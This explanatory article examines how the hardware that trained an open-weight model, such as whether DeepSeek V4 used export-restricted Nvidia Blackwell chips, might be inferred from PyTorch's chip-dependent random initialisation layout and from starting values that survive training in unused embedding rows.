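# Detecting restricted AI chips from the traces they leave in a trained model

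## Restricted chips, released models and the traces that link them

The United States bars exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Several Chinese developers publish their AI models as files that anyone can download, and each file contains billions of numbers calculated by chips. A few features of those numbers depend on the type of chip. Detecting restricted chips from a trained model means finding these features and using them to infer the hardware, without the developer's help and perhaps against its wishes. The technique is new, and before it, public evidence about which chips trained which Chinese models consisted mostly of what informants, officials and the developers themselves chose to say.

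### The allegation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 a senior official in the Trump administration accused DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, of training its next model on Blackwell chips, the US company Nvidia's most advanced. The official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported both the accusation and the US government's belief that DeepSeek would remove the "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips.

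The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters also did not report what the indicators were, so they could have been lines of code, log entries or something inside the model.

The responses added little. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department, which oversees export controls, replied. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected in general terms to "expansive use of export controls". Two former Biden White House officials, Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, treated the accusation as true and cited it as a reason not to sell China more chips. The next day a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the claim about the indicators was accurate, and whether Chinese firms had any way to use Blackwell chips without violating the controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered, "I'm not familiar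 with what you mentioned," according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026).

A second story, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), put the prediction more weakly (DeepSeek "may seek to" remove the indicators). It added that, according to the official, DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had trained the model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Two other sources said that DeepSeek had given Huawei several weeks to tune its software for the new model and had shown the model to neither Nvidia nor its US rival AMD. Giving Huawei this early access is consistent with preparing a cover story, but equally consistent with DeepSeek simply wanting its model to run well on Chinese hardware.

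In December 2025 the technology news site The Information had already reported, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), that smugglers installed Blackwell chips in data centres outside China, waited for the equipment makers' inspection, then took the machines apart and shipped them into China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* puts the number of chips at "several thousand" and says the report relied on six unnamed sources. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters", that the idea seemed far-fetched and that it pursued every tip.

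DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on 24 April 2026, in a large version (V4-Pro) and a small one (V4-Flash). Accounts of which chips trained it differ, and all of them rest on unverified statements. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used for training, while Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. The correspondent Baptista reported that Huawei, hours after the release, said its chips had done only part of V4-Flash's training. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* stated that DeepSeek had still trained the model on Nvidia chips. The training sections of DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), list token counts, batch sizes and learning rates but name no chip.

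### GPUs and export controls

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many small calculations at the same time, which both drawing images on a screen and training AI models require. An Nvidia GPU contains more than a hundred processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM runs many threads, which execute the same short program on different pieces of the data. To fill a block of a million positions with numbers, for example, the software must assign positions to threads, and the assignment can depend on how many SMs are available.

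Most large chips have manufacturing flaws, so the maker switches off some cores, or SMs, on each one and sells every chip of a type with the same number active. Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-centre chips includes the H100, H800 and H200. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, and also the GB200 and GB300, which pair Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia central processor. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic report from November 2026, gives 148 active SMs for the B200 and B300 and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. That difference of four can be enough to tell the two groups apart.

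A chip is restricted if its export to China needs a US licence. The rules have changed several times. Reuters reported in February 2026 that President Trump had signalled in August 2025 that he might allow a scaled-down Blackwell to be sold to China, then changed his mind. In December he agreed to let Chinese firms buy the H200, but conditions on the approvals were still delaying shipments in February. Blackwell stayed barred throughout. There was less doubt about which chip DeepSeek had used for its earlier models, because the company had named the H800.

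### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with any text it receives. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. V4-Flash has 284 billion of them and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion.

Initialisation gives every weight a starting value before training. The values are usually random, because weights that all started the same would tend to keep learning the same thing. A computer generates these values with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns one number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is identical every time the procedure runs from the same seed.

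Training then changes the weights a little at a time. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The software calculates how to change each weight to make the predictions slightly better, makes the changes and repeats the process. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a recipe in which each step shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction and then subtracts a correction. V4-Flash read 32 trillion tokens in batches of at most 75.5 million, which means it took more than 420,000 steps. This long stage is called pre-training. It is followed by post-training, which shapes the model into a usable assistant. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and used more than ten of them as teachers for the single model it released. Training a modern model therefore involves a chain of runs, and a developer need not do them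 all on the same machines.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, files that hold all the model's weights at one moment, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Most never leave the company. Released checkpoints are those the public can download, and DeepSeek posted V4's on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Reuters reported that users had downloaded DeepSeek's models from the site more than 75 million times by February 2026.

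When a company only sells access to its model, customers send text and get text back without seeing the weights. An open release gives outsiders every weight, at whatever precision the file stores. It cannot be undone because copies spread at once, and analysts can apply a method invented this year to a file from two years ago. A developer who wants to hide which chips trained the model therefore has to remove the traces from the checkpoint before release, and has to guess what people will later learn to look for.

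### Where traces arise and who can see them

A trace is any feature of a model that depends on the hardware or software used to produce it. Traces arise at different points in a model's history, and when they arise largely determines who can examine them. In the table below, an auditor is anyone with access to internal records, whether by agreement or legal compulsion.

| Trace | Public, with a released checkpoint | Paying user | Auditor |
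|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Yes, where training has left a remnant | No | Yes, from the seed or the earliest checkpoint |
| Rounding differences | Hardly; training buries them in the weights | At most those of the chip that serves the answers | Yes, by repeating a logged calculation |
| Number formats | Those in the file | Rarely | Also those used only during training |
| Software | Published code | No more than the public | The actual training code |
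| Documents | Technical reports and announcements | No more than the public | Invoices, logs and correspondence |

A model's starting values carry a trace of the chip that generated them. On a GPU, many threads draw random numbers at once, and the thread layout determines where each number is written. With the same seed, two chips with different numbers of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) can therefore put the same numbers in a different order. If enough of that order survives training, anyone with the checkpoint can detect it.

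Rounding differences arise in nearly every calculation that follows. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is too small to register. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among its SMs, and the split can differ from chip to chip. For one part of training, *DeepSeek-V4* describes keeping a separate running total for each SM and then adding the totals in a fixed order, so that the same run gives the same bits every time. A chip with a different number of SMs would presumably have a different set of totals to add, so its results could still differ.

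The answers a paying user gets come from whatever chip is running the model that day, and that chip's rounding carries no direct information about the chip that trained the model.

The number format of the weights is the easiest trace to see, but it is weak evidence of which chip trained the model. A number in FP4 has four bits and 16 possible patterns, while one in FP8 has eight bits and 256. V4 stores a large part of its weights in FP4, for which Blackwell has dedicated circuits and Hopper has none. During training, however, the software rounded the weights to FP4 and then converted them back to FP8 for the arithmetic, with no loss, so that DeepSeek could reuse its existing FP8 training system unchanged. Hopper supports FP8, so the FP4 weights don't show that DeepSeek used Blackwell. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running the model on an AMD chip that has no FP4 circuits,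 by unpacking the numbers as it goes. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes training on Huawei's chips in three FP4 formats, including one of Nvidia's, that the software emulated.

Software has a similar weakness. DeepSeek published some of V4's code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which shows that its engineers work with Nvidia GPUs. They also tested the same scheme on Huawei's Ascend chips. Published code shows only what a company can run. Establishing which chips it used would require its internal training code and logs.

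Documents can be the most direct trace, but the important ones are private. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) describes a congressional committee's findings about Nvidia's technical assistance to DeepSeek, which were based on documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. An outsider who has only a downloaded checkpoint lacks comparable evidence.

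### Four questions that come apart

In February, the official claimed that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwell chips, that the chips were in Inner Mongolia and that this could violate US export controls. The study of checkpoints adds a question the official had no reason to raise, namely which chip produced the starting values.

That chip need not be the one that trained the model. Initialisation is brief, and a developer can save the result and load it on other machines. Later stages of training can also move to different hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports post-training that adjusted all the weights of the V4 models on a cluster of Huawei Ascend chips. The resulting models therefore got their starting values from one set of hardware and their latest changes from another. Huawei also claims that its chips did part of V4-Flash's original training, and if that is true, the released model was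 already a mixture. Unemployment Labs therefore treats its chip readings as findings about how the weights were initialised, and as supporting evidence, but not proof, of which chips did the training.

Identifying a chip is separate from locating it, because a B200 does the same arithmetic in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the US government's claim that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, both bought Blackwell systems and rented cloud computing abroad. The weights could look the same whether a model was trained on the purchased systems or the rented ones.

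Whether anyone broke a law depends on facts that can't be read from a model's weights, such as who bought the chips, through which company and under which rules at the time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that US officials were worried in June 2026 that Chinese firms had acquired Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries, and that new guidance was meant to close the loophole. A firm that bought its chips that way might have trained a model entirely on Blackwells and still have an argument that it did so legally.

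## How a GPU fills a new model with random numbers

The order of a model's starting values depends on the chip because of how the training software generates random numbers and divides the work among a GPU's threads. Nobody designed this dependence as a way to identify chips.

### Philox

Traditional pseudorandom generators are sequential. They keep an internal state and use a fixed rule to turn it into the next one, so reaching the millionth number normally means computing the 999,999 before it. This is awkward on a GPU, where hundreds of thousands of threads need numbers at once. Each thread could run its own generator, but storing all their states would take a lot of memory. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training AI models, still uses a sequential generator called the Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors. Its state takes about 2.5 kilobytes, so a copy for each of the 303,104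 threads that PyTorch runs on a B200 would take about 750 megabytes.

Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers*, published in 2011, proposed generators with no state to pass along. In these "counter-based" generators the nth random number is simply a function of n:

xₙ = bₖ(n)

Here k is a key, and bₖ is a scrambling function of the kind cryptographers use. It turns regular inputs (0, 1, 2, 3) into outputs with no visible pattern. The millionth number takes no longer to compute than the first, and no thread has to wait for another.

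Philox is one of these generators, and PyTorch's GPU routines use a version of it called Philox4x32-10, according to the *Generator* page of PyTorch's documentation. Its key is the seed. The n in the formula is a 128-bit number. Half of it holds a stream number, which PyTorch sets to the thread's number, and the other half holds a counter that tracks the thread's position in its stream. The function returns four random 32-bit integers. When a thread has used all four, it adds one to its counter and runs the function again.

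To scramble its 128-bit input, Philox first splits it into four 32-bit words. In each round, it multiplies two of the words by fixed constants, splits each product into an upper and a lower half, mixes the upper halves bit by bit with the other two words and the key, and rearranges the results. It then adds a constant to the key before the next round. Salmon and colleagues found that seven rounds were enough to pass their statistical tests, and PyTorch's version runs ten for safety. Philox uses only whole-number arithmetic, so there is no rounding, and every chip produces exactly the same output from the same input.

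*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) lists the four numbers that the generator should produce for seed 0, thread 0 and counter 0. In decimal, the first two are 1,713,891,541 and 3,781,805,453. Changing one digit of the seed gives four numbers with no apparent relation to these.

To assess how random Philox's output is, Wartel and Hill (2026), in *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing*, ran a demanding battery of 106 tests on it from 2,002 different starting states. It passed every test from about 70% of them. This result is better than it sounds, because the best rival generator passed every test from 72%, and with so many tests even perfectly random numbers would occasionally fail one.

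### PyTorch's thread layout

Philox can produce results that don't depend on the chip. Salmon and colleagues pointed out that a program can derive the inputs from the machine (the thread number, for example) or from the data (the position to fill), and that using the data gives the same numbers on any machine. Lecture slides from Florida State University recommend dividing up the counter, rather than giving each thread its own key, when results must match across different thread counts.

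PyTorch ties the streams to threads. The developers who moved its routine for uniform random numbers to Philox wrote in PyTorch's *Move THCTensor_(uniform) to ATen (#20292)* that they chose this kind of loop "to achieve peak effective bandwidth", meaning for speed. The idea is to start exactly as many threads as the chip can hold at once and have each fill many positions, rather than start a new thread for every position.

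PyTorch's source code works out the number of threads, T, as follows. It puts threads in groups of 256. It asks the chip how many threads one SM can hold, which for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips is 2,048, so eight groups fit on each SM. It then multiplies by the number of SMs. For a large block of weights, therefore:

T = 2,048 × SMs

This gives 270,336 threads for Hopper chips with 132 active SMs, 303,104 for the B200 and B300 with 148, and 311,296 for the GB200 and GB300 with 152.

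The threads then fill the block in strides of T. Thread 0 fills positions 0, T, 2T and so on, while thread 1 fills positions 1, T + 1, 2T + 1 and so on. In general, position i gets its number from thread i mod T (the remainder when i is divided by T), on that thread's draw number floor(i/T) (i/T rounded down), where draw 0 is the thread's first. Each run of Philox supplies four draws, so a thread fills four positions, each T apart, before its counter moves on.

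Two other pieces of software confirm the formula. The PyTorch file *rng_prims.py*, hosted by the Linux distribution Debian, repeats the thread calculation in readable Python, with a comment naming the original code it copies. The function *random_normal*, from Modular, a maker of competing AI software, reproduces PyTorch's random numbers exactly, but only for the first four draws of each thread. Its documentation gives the same rule for positions and threads. On a B200, four draws per thread produce about 1.2 million numbers, according to the documentation (4 × 303,104 threads = 1,212,416).

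Bertrand and colleagues instead describe PyTorch as using one thread for every number it produces. This is correct for their examples of three and five numbers but wrong for blocks larger than T, which are the only blocks where the difference between chips appears.

### A worked example

Suppose that three chips each fill a large block from the same seed and the same starting counter.

| Position | Hopper, 132 SMs | B200 or B300, 148 SMs | GB200 or GB300, 152 SMs |
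|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Thread 200,000, first draw | Thread 200,000, first draw | Thread 200,000, first draw |
| 300,000 | Thread 29,664, second draw | Thread 300,000, first draw | Thread 300,000, first draw |
| 305,000 | Thread 34,664, second draw | Thread 1,896, second draw | Thread 305,000, first draw |
| 1,000,000 | Thread 188,992, fourth draw | Thread 90,688, fourth draw | Thread 66,112, fourth draw |

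At position 200,000, all three chips write the same number because none of them has run out of threads. By position 300,000, the Hopper chip has used all 270,336 of its threads and started again from thread 0, so it writes the second draw of thread 300,000 − 270,336 = 29,664. The two Blackwell chips, the B200 and GB200, still have an unused thread for that position, so they both write that thread's first draw. They differ at position 305,000, because the B200 has started again from thread 0 by then and the GB200 has not.

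A matrix of 7,168 rows and 2,048 columns has 14,680,064 positions. If a Hopper chip and a B200 each fill it from the same seed, the two versions share about 89% of their random numbers, but only the first 270,336 positions, fewer than 2% of the total, hold the same number in both. An analyst who knows the seed can therefore generate the matrix once with each chip's layout and see which version fits the trained model, with millions of positions to compare.

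The chip also affects where the next block starts in the random sequence. After filling a block, PyTorch moves the starting counter past everything that any thread has used. In the matrix above, the busiest threads each need 55 draws on a Hopper chip, 49 on a B200 and 48 on a GB200, which take 14, 13 and 12 runs of Philox respectively. The next block therefore starts at counter 14, 13 or 12, so even its first positions differ between these chips.

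### The same effect on real cards

PyTorch's users have been running into this for years, usually as an annoyance. In a question on the PyTorch forum, *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, someone generated a million uniform random numbers from the same seed on three Nvidia cards and printed a few of them:

| Positions | RTX 3090 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,952 and 125,953 | 0.5954, 0.2597 | 0.4867, 0.9688 | 0.4867, 0.9688 |
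| 221,184 and 221,185 | 0.1930, 0.9421 | 0.5954, 0.2597 | 0.7291, 0.4280 |

The formula explains all of these results. The RTX 3090, a gaming card, has 82 SMs that hold 1,536 threads each, so its T is 125,952. The A100 has 108 SMs that hold 2,048 threads each, so its T is 221,184. The values 0.5954 and 0.2597 are the second draws of threads 0 and 1, and they appear on both cards exactly where the threads start again. The H100 has more threads than either card, so it had not yet reached that point.

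Normally distributed numbers behave the same way. In *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*, a user with a GeForce GTX 950M laptop card found that its numbers matched those of a rented machine only up to position 10,239. The break came after 10,240 numbers because the card has five SMs, and 5 × 2,048 is 10,240.

In both threads, PyTorch's answer was that this is expected. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page last updated in May 2026, warns that completely reproducible results "are not guaranteed across PyTorch releases, individual commits, or different platforms". The layout may therefore change, so an analyst has to know which version of PyTorch a developer was likely using.

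### Small blocks, identical chips and split matrices

The order of the numbers in a block smaller than T does not help identify the chip, because every position gets the first draw of its own thread on every chip with enough threads. Distinguishing Hopper from Blackwell requires a block of more than 270,336 positions, and distinguishing a B200 from a GB200 requires more than 303,104. Large language models have many matrices well above these sizes, but they also have blocks too small to use.

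A user who posted *Reproducibility Issue of torch.tensor.exponential_()* saw the threshold without knowing what it was. A block of 126,100 numbers came out differently on different machines, while one of 97,000 did not, and the user remarked that "The shape MATTERS". *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which aims to let an auditor repeat someone else's training run exactly, compared five types of Nvidia GPU and found that all five agreed up to 40,960 numbers. With one more number, the oldest card, which the paper calls a T40, produced different results from the rest. The paper's solution was to generate large blocks in pieces of at most 40,960 numbers and join them. A developer who generated a model's starting values this way would also leave no sign of the thread count in them.

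Chips with the same number of active SMs and the same number of threads per SM produce identical layouts, as the H100 SXM, the H200 and the H800 do. The H100 SXM, the version of the H100 that plugs directly into a server's main board, has 132 active SMs. The H200 is essentially the same processor with more and faster memory, and the H800 is a version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links to other chips. The formula doesn't include memory or link speed, so Unemployment Labs reports all three as "Hopper". A Hopper result therefore can't distinguish a chip that Nvidia was once allowed to sell to China from one that it wasn't. The method also can't separate a B200 from a B300, or a GB200 from a GB300, but this matters less because all four are restricted.

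Because large models don't fit on one chip, developers often cut a matrix into pieces and have each GPU fill its own piece, normally with a different seed or starting counter so that the pieces don't begin as copies of one another. Each GPU counts positions from the start of its own piece. If the 7,168 × 2,048 matrix is cut down the middle, so that each of two GPUs holds 1,024 columns, the second row starts at position 2,048 in the whole matrix but at position 1,024 in the left-hand piece. An analyst who assumes the wrong cut compares the wrong positions and finds nothing, even with the correct seed and chip. Pieces can also fall below the threshold. Cutting this matrix into eight equal pieces leaves 1,835,008 positions in each, well above the threshold, but cutting it into 64 leaves 229,376, which is fewer than the number of threads on a Hopper chip.

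### From whole numbers to weights

Philox produces whole numbers between 0 and about 4.3 billion, all equally likely. Dividing them by 2³² gives evenly spread fractions between 0 and 1. But a language model's starting weights usually follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most weights close to zero and a few farther out.

The standard conversion is the Box–Muller transform, which takes two uniform numbers, u₁ and u₂, and returns two independent normal ones:

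z₁ = √(−2 ln u₁) × sin(2πu₂)

z₂ = √(−2 ln u₁) × cos(2πu₂)

The two results are like the vertical and horizontal coordinates of a dart on a board, where u₂ sets a random direction from the centre and u₁ sets the distance. PyTorch uses cuRAND, Nvidia's library for random numbers, for this step. TensorFlow, a competing framework, uses the same transform, as *On Using Quasirandom Sequences in Machine Learning for Model Weight Initialization* (2024) shows from its code.

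For seed 0, thread 0 and counter 0, the two whole numbers from Philox give the fractions u₁ = 0.39905 and u₂ = 0.88052. The transform turns these into −0.9247 and 0.9911. PyTorch then multiplies them by the standard deviation the developer chose. If that is 0.02, the starting weights are −0.0185 and 0.0198. These are thread 0's first two draws, so −0.0185 goes to position 0 on every chip, while 0.0198 goes to position 270,336 on an H100, 303,104 on a B200 and 311,296 on a GB200.

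*rng philox*, a short Python program on Hugging Face, carries out the Philox rounds on an ordinary processor, so it can recompute a GPU's random numbers without the GPU.

Unlike Philox, the transform involves rounding. A computer can't calculate a logarithm or a sine exactly, so a maths library approximates them, and two libraries can use slightly different formulas or do the steps in a different order. PyTorch can't call Nvidia's cuRAND on AMD's chips, but AMD's *CURAND API supported by ROC* matches cuRAND's functions and data types with equivalents in AMD's own library, rocRAND. Given the same seed and thread count, an AMD chip would draw the same whole numbers as an Nvidia chip and put them in the same places, but some of the resulting weights could differ in the last digit or so. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so the difference is too small to affect how the model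 learns, but it might let an analyst tell the two manufacturers' chips apart.

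## Which starting values survive training

The order of a model's starting values is useful as evidence only if some trace of them survives training. A small share of the weights never receive a correction, and these keep their starting pattern almost perfectly. Training changes the rest hundreds of thousands of times and leaves at most a faint remnant of the pattern, which an analyst can sometimes detect because there are so many weights to compare.

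### Rows that training never corrects

A language model's input embedding is a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model uses a token's number to look up its row, which holds up to several thousand weights that represent the token in all later calculations.

The correction to each weight depends on its gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if the weight rose slightly. When a token doesn't occur in a batch, the model doesn't look up its row, so the row can't affect the error and its gradient is exactly zero. For a token that never occurs in the training text, the gradient is zero at every step.

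Unused tokens are common because developers fix the vocabulary before training and often reserve some tokens for later use. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 repositories of open models and found input rows that had shrunk almost to zero in 92 of them. In 67 of the 92, real text could still produce at least one of the affected tokens. These tokens included pieces of Telugu and Basque words in an Nvidia model and chat markers in a Moonshot model.

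Other rows have no token. Developers often round the number of rows up to one that suits the GPU, for example from 50,257 to 50,304, a multiple of 128. No input text can use the 47 extra rows, which are called padding.

A single row has far fewer weights than a chip has threads, but its position in the table can still help to identify the chip. With 4,096 weights to a row, the first padding row in this example starts at position 205,852,672. If one GPU filled the whole table, each starting value in that row is its thread's draw 761 on a Hopper chip and draw 679 on a B200.

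The output side of the model behaves differently. It has a second table, with one row per token, that turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next and lowers all the others, including those that never occur, so even an unused output row gets a gradient at every step. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) expected these unused rows to end up pointing in a similar direction, and used that to find tokens a model had barely learned.

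"Tied" models use one table for both input and output. Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for usable tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models they checked, but in none of the 101 tied ones. In a tied model, the output gradients keep an unused row at a normal size but also alter its pattern. A row that has shrunk to nearly zero is therefore better evidence than one of normal size.

### Weight decay

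The rows wither because of weight decay, the slight shrinkage at each step that stops weights from growing too large. AdamW, the main training method for large language models, updates a weight w as follows:

new w = (1 − learning rate × decay) × w − learning rate × correction

The correction depends on the weight's current and past gradients. It is zero for a row that has never had a gradient, so only the multiplication applies.

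With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies an untouched weight by 0.99998. After 100,000 steps, the weight is about 14% of its starting value. The two starting weights worked out earlier, −0.0185 and 0.0198, would become −0.0025 and 0.0027. In practice the learning rate changes during training, but this makes little difference to the method because the shrinkage depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, multiplied by the decay.

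Every weight in the row shrinks by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. Cosine similarity measures how closely two patterns match by treating each list of numbers as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths, and close to 0 for two long lists of unrelated random numbers. The shrunken row has a cosine similarity of 1 with the starting row.

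Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a small model whose training text left out 500 of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary. After 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, the input rows for all 500 tokens had shrunk to about 41% of their starting values, matching the prediction to five significant digits.

OLMoE-1B-7B, a model whose developers published its training text, had 251 near-zero rows. None of the corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from that text. Over about 1.2 million steps, weight decay had reduced 250 of these rows to roughly four trillionths of their starting length. Random rows of this width differ in length by about 1.56%, and the 250 shrunken rows still differed by 1.59%. This is what one would expect if only weight decay had changed them, although the comparison tests their length, not their pattern.

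### Rounding

Developers usually train with 32-bit copies of the weights and publish lower-precision ones. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two or three significant digits, so rounding changes each weight by at most 0.4%. A rounded row of weights has a cosine similarity above 0.99999 with the original. Much cruder rounding would still leave a usable pattern, because even if a format kept only the sign of each weight, a normally distributed row would have a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original.

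Very small numbers are a bigger problem. The unused weights in OLMoE are typically around 0.00000000000007. BF16 can store numbers far smaller than that, but FP16, another 16-bit format, rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero. A developer who converted such a model to FP16 would set these weights to zero, perhaps without noticing.

Rounding during training can preserve starting values. If the software kept its only copy of the weights in BF16 and rounded to the nearest value, a reduction of one part in 50,000 would be too small to change a weight, so an unused row would stay exactly as it started.

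### The Pythia padding rows

The most precise measurement on a real language model comes from a study of a different question. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examines how one model can pass a preference, such as a liking for bears, to another through seemingly unrelated data. To test whether the two models must share their starting values, the study used variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model with many public checkpoints. According to Pythia's developers, three of the variants were trained on the same text in the same order as the original but started from different seeds.

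To check this, they compared the earliest checkpoints with the original model's. Of the 148 blocks of weights, 98 start at fixed values in every model, so only the other 50 depend on the seed. At step 0, these 50 blocks were as far from the original's as independent random numbers should be, but at step 1 they were identical to the original's, so something had replaced the new starting values with the old ones.

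Tang and colleagues used the padding rows to rule out the possibility that the step 1 files were wrong and training had really continued from step 0. They compared these rows at step 1 with the same rows in the final models, 143,000 steps in. In all three variants the cosine similarity was above 0.999999997, an angle of less than 0.005 degrees. The finished models had therefore been trained from the original's starting values, contrary to their description, so the researchers had to train new models with different seeds.

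When the researchers retrained Pythia-160M with a newer version of its training code, the padding rows shrank more than they had with the old version. This led them to discover that the two versions lowered the learning rate on different schedules, so the total learning rate over training was about 6% higher in the newer one. Padding rows therefore show both how the model started, by their direction, and how much they have decayed since, by their length.

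This case was easy because a saved copy of the starting values existed. Someone who suspects that a company used restricted chips normally has only the finished weights and must work out what the starting values would have been.

### Ordinary trained weights

Nearly all of a model's weights do receive gradients, so training adds an update to them at every step, on top of the decay. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) shows that a finished AdamW weight is a mixture of its starting value and all the later updates. The starting value's share is the same product as for an unused row, which is 14% in the example above. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the weights as a moving average with a memory of roughly 1 ÷ (learning rate × decay) steps, or 50,000 here.

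A rough calculation shows how easily an analyst could detect the surviving share. Suppose the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.02, the finished weights have one of 0.03, and the updates are unrelated to the starting values. The correlation between the starting values and the finished weights is then the surviving share times 0.02 ÷ 0.03. For a matrix of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, the last column below gives this correlation in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for unrelated numbers.

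| Steps | Share of starting value left | Correlation with start | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82% | 0.55 | about 2,090 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 0.09 | about 350 |
| 420,000 | 0.02% | 0.00015 | 0.6 |

A correlation of 0.09 would be too weak to see on a graph, but across 14.7 million weights it is far too large to be chance. After 420,000 steps at these rates, about the length of V4-Flash's training, one matrix would no longer be enough, and the analyst would have to combine hundreds. After a run like OLMoE's, this direct remnant of the starting values would be effectively gone.

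The updates may, however, depend on the starting values, which would make the real correlation higher. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) tracked the sign of every weight in a 12-layer model during 5,000 steps of training. Half of the signs would have flipped if the finished weights were unrelated to the starting ones, but the actual share typically stayed well below that. Their explanation is that a weight has to pass through zero to change sign, and most weights rarely come close. The effect grew stronger with model size, from about 30 million weights to more than 10 billion. But they ran everything on a single A100, so the largest models can have been trained on only a small fraction of the text used in a commercial run, and it is unclear how far the result applies to commercial models.

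There is a theoretical reason to expect starting values to persist more in large models. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) points out that training updates line up with the signals passing through a layer, whereas the random starting values point in every direction. An update can therefore change a layer's behaviour a great deal while barely changing each weight. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random weights, a rank-one update, the simplest kind, can affect a signal as strongly as the entire matrix ever does, while changing each weight by only about 3% of its typical size. This percentage shrinks as the matrix gets wider.

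But many such updates add up. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that weights move far from their starting values, and treats this as evidence against "lazy training", the theory that networks learn while their weights hardly move. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the spread of the weights grows during training and that weight decay only partly limits this growth. Some trace of the starting values could still survive, because a weight can move by more than its original size and still be slightly more likely to end with the sign it started with.

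A model's outputs also seem to retain a trace of its starting values. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) fed random text to models before and after training and found a weak correlation between the two sets of outputs. The correlations were higher on average than for models with different starting values, although the two ranges overlapped. SeedPrints, a method for tracing which model another descends from, relies on this kind of inherited bias.

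### What weakens the remnant

More steps, larger learning rates and stronger decay dilute the starting values in ordinary weights. Developers have reason to want this, since Bergsma and colleagues treat the random start's influence as a source of error that training should remove. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found similar effects in image-recognition networks. With a low learning rate and the simplest training method, accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the scale of the starting values, and training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this. A higher learning rate and strong decay together cut the variation to 0.3 points. They measured the effect of the starting scale rather than whether individual values survived, so this is only indirect evidence about traces.

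None of this affects unused rows as long as the storage format can represent their values, but they can lose their starting pattern if their tokens come into use. A small vocabulary may have no unused tokens, and a developer may start using reserved ones in post-training, for instance to mark the turns of a conversation. When a row whose weights have shrunk almost to zero finally gets a gradient, a single normal update can be billions of times larger than those weights and erase the old pattern at once. Training on English text, code and mathematics seems to pose little danger. Liu and colleagues sampled 8,000 documents from each of several such datasets and found none of the near-zero tokens.

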